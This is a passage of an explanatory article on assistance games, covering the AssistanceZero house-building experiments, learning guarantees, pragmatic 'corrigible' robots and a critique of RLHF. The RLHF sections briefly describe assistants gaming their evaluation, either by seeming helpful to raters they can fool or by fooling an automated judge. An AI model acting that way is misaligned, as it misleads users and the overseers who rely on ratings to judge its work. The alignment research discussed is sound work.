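With the chosen model, a simulated human working alone used 245 block actions and completed 90 per cent of the house. With help from AssistanceZero, the simulated human used 179 and completed 93 per cent, and the assistant built 26 per cent of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained two assistants to resemble commercial ones. The first predicted the human's next action and took that action when its confidence was high, much like code-completion software. The second was the same network after further training to imitate a human assistant. Each built about 3 per cent of the house or less and saved the human four or five actions.

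Sixteen people then built houses with the real game controls. After a practice round, each built the same house four more times: alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human player. The order varied between participants to account for learning, and they weren't told which assistant they had. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the imitation assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They used significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

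Participants were impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high. When the human broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the others without specific instruction to do so. Breaking the block gave evidence about the human's plan, just as a shutdown order gives evidence about what the human wants in the off-switch game.

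These results show that a network can learn to act under uncertainty about an enormous number of goals. They are weaker evidence on whether assistance games are better than other ways of training an assistant, because the imitation assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions with a human helper, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation for as long as its designers wanted. The experiment was also designed to meet several of the theory's assumptions. Each participant had one fixed goal and could see it, the assistant had trained on similar houses, and the score measured exactly what the participant was trying to do. No one tested whether the assistant would let people switch it off.

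### Learning together over many rounds

AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to find a good strategy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) gave the first efficient learning algorithms with such a guarantee, for a game that the two players repeat many times.

In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts. The assistant sees her action but not her preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. They start with no agreed language, so they must learn from experience what each of her actions should mean.

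With ten preferences and five actions for each player, the human can signal her preferences in 5¹⁰ ways and the assistant can respond in 5⁵ ways, which gives about 30 billion combinations. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid searching them all by using diminishing returns. One can think of a strategy as a list that pairs each signal with a response. For any preference, the human uses whichever pair suits it best, so a new pair adds less when the list already has good ones. There are efficient methods for approximately solving problems with this structure.

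They measure success by

regret = (1 − 1/e) × (reward of the best fixed pair of strategies) − (reward earned),

where 1 − 1/e is about 0.63. Over T rounds, regret grows no faster than roughly T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the best pair would earn 0.8 a round, the players are eventually guaranteed about 0.51. If they start with a shared codebook that links sequences of her actions to the assistant's strategies, regret grows only as fast as about √T. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction than 0.63, assuming that a standard conjecture about computational complexity holds.

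"Eventually" can mean after a very large number of rounds. With five actions each, the first bound falls below 0.1 per round only after about four billion rounds, and the second after about 250,000, even ignoring logarithmic factors and setting the unstated constants to 1. These are worst-case figures, so real learning may be much faster.

The guarantee also has several restrictions:

- The sets of preferences and actions are finite, and an action in one round doesn't affect the world in the next.
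- The assistant sees the reward after each round. In the original assistance game, the robot never sees it.
- The human's preferences can change, but something outside the game must fix the whole sequence in advance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that learning has fundamental limits if preferences can depend on earlier rounds, which excludes an assistant that changes what its user wants.
- The human has to follow a particular algorithm. She works out a good joint plan from her past preferences and plays her half of it, changing it seldom enough for the assistant to keep up.

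The last restriction is the hardest for real people to meet. The assistant's designer has more freedom than the user, because the assistant can use any of a broad class of standard learning methods.

### Games that one action can settle

The other July 2026 paper, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), identifies games that a robot can solve exactly and quickly. It builds on the teaching human and "pragmatic" robot that Fisac and colleagues introduced in 2017, and examines when a single human action can give the robot all the information it needs.

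In one example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The human places a block first, then the robot places the last one. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

Suppose the robot gives the wide shape a probability of 0.2, and the human wants that shape and places a block at the side. A robot using ordinary IRL assumes that she acts as if she were alone. Someone who wanted the wide shape would always start at the side, and someone who wanted the tall one would do so half the time. The probability of the wide shape rises to

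0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.33,

so the robot places its block on top and finishes the tall shape. If she had started on top instead, the robot would have been certain that she wanted the tall shape. Nothing she can do will get her the wide one, however rational the robot thinks she is. The same is true whenever the robot's initial probability is below one third.

A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape could have avoided confusion by starting on top. It therefore interprets a block at the side as a request for the wide shape, places its own block at the side, and earns the pair the full reward. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives an optimal strategy for the whole game if every goal has its own distinguishing actions and using those actions does not reduce the reward the pair can earn. Their algorithm checks both conditions in time proportional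 to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions each player has.

The proof also assumes a perfectly rational human. With the illustration's settings, a block at the side raises the robot's probability for the wide shape to only 0.31 if the human's reliability β is 1, to 0.71 if β is 5, and to 0.95 if β is 10.

A robot that expects teaching can also do harm if the human isn't teaching. Suppose a perfectly rational human acts as if alone and wants the wide shape 20 per cent of the time. The IRL robot always builds the tall shape and averages 1.6 points out of 2. The pragmatic robot always builds the wide shape when she wants it, but it misreads half of the requests for the tall one and averages 1.2. If she does teach, the pragmatic robot averages 2. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that pragmatic robots still have an advantage because they respond more to what people do, which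 gives people more control over the result. They call the robot corrigible in this sense. People can steer it towards any goal on its list, but the example doesn't include an off switch or a goal missing from the list.

### Training from human ratings

Developers of language-model assistants instead train a model on a large body of text, then on examples of good responses, and then by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the last stage, people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the assistant learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This resembles the two-stage method that Shah and colleagues compared with assistance, since most of the learning about what people want happens before users interact with the assistant.

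Learning from feedback has an advantage over a handwritten reward function. Shah told the podcast TalkRL that someone writing a reward function has to consider every situation that could arise, whereas someone giving feedback only has to say what the system should do in particular cases.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF may reward an assistant more for appearing helpful than for being helpful, because raters can be fooled. They also argue that it discourages the assistant from asking what the user meant, because raters usually judge one response at a time.

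Suppose a request has two possible meanings, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Raters give 1 to an answer that fits the user's meaning, 0 to one that doesn't, and 0.3 to a clarifying question, because it hasn't solved anything yet. An assistant trained on single responses will guess, since guessing the likelier meaning scores 0.6 on average and asking scores 0.3. If its reward depended on the whole conversation, with 0.1 off for the delay, asking would score 0.9. The fault is in what the raters judge, so developers could correct it by having them rate whole conversations, or by telling them to value good questions, without adopting an assistance game.

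AssistanceZero doesn't show which approach leads to better questions, because its assistant couldn't ask any and could only watch the human build. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare it with an assistant trained by full RLHF. They explain that more than half of an assistant's actions in the game are usually movements, and that a rater could hardly say whether one step left was better than one step up.

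They do sketch how to train a language model in an assistance game. Messages would be the actions, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would read the description and judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests that the user never sees, so the assistant would be rewarded for fixing bugs the user hadn't noticed.

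This would reward an assistant for asking about a task it couldn't yet identify. It would also give the assistant less incentive to deceive the user, because fooling her would not satisfy the judge. But the assistant could still gain by fooling the judge, and designers would have to trust the simulated user and the collection of tasks.

### Why there are so few such systems

Chan thinks assistance games have had a fair chance. He writes that they were "just too hard to directly apply to large models and complicated settings in practice". By 2022, RLHF had become the usual method. It does not have a human acting alongside the AI or explicitly model the human's uncertainty about what she wants. Chan also thinks the theory was not very fruitful and that nobody in AI safety has really built on his own paper.

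Laidlaw and colleagues say that researchers had largely dismissed assistance games for complex tasks because the obstacles seemed insurmountable. The field is small. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents*, a guide to current research, lists only a handful of recent papers, several of which share authors.

AssistanceZero weakens the claim that assistance games can't be combined with deep learning, which Alexander had reported as MIRI's view in 2022. Its network produces an explicit probability for every block, and its search uses those probabilities to choose actions. But it depends on a simulator that can draw a complete goal at random and score every action against it exactly. Designers can build such a simulator for block houses, and perhaps for programs with tests. Building one for a person who wants career advice is much harder, so Chan's objection still has force for general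 assistants.

Some researchers have responded by dropping goal inference. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train an assistant to increase the effect of the human's actions on what happens, on the principle that someone with more control can reach her goal, whatever it is, in fewer steps. Their method outperformed earlier ones on simple benchmarks and worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. It needs no prior over goals but, like the "empowering" actions Russell described, relies on the person to use her extra control well.
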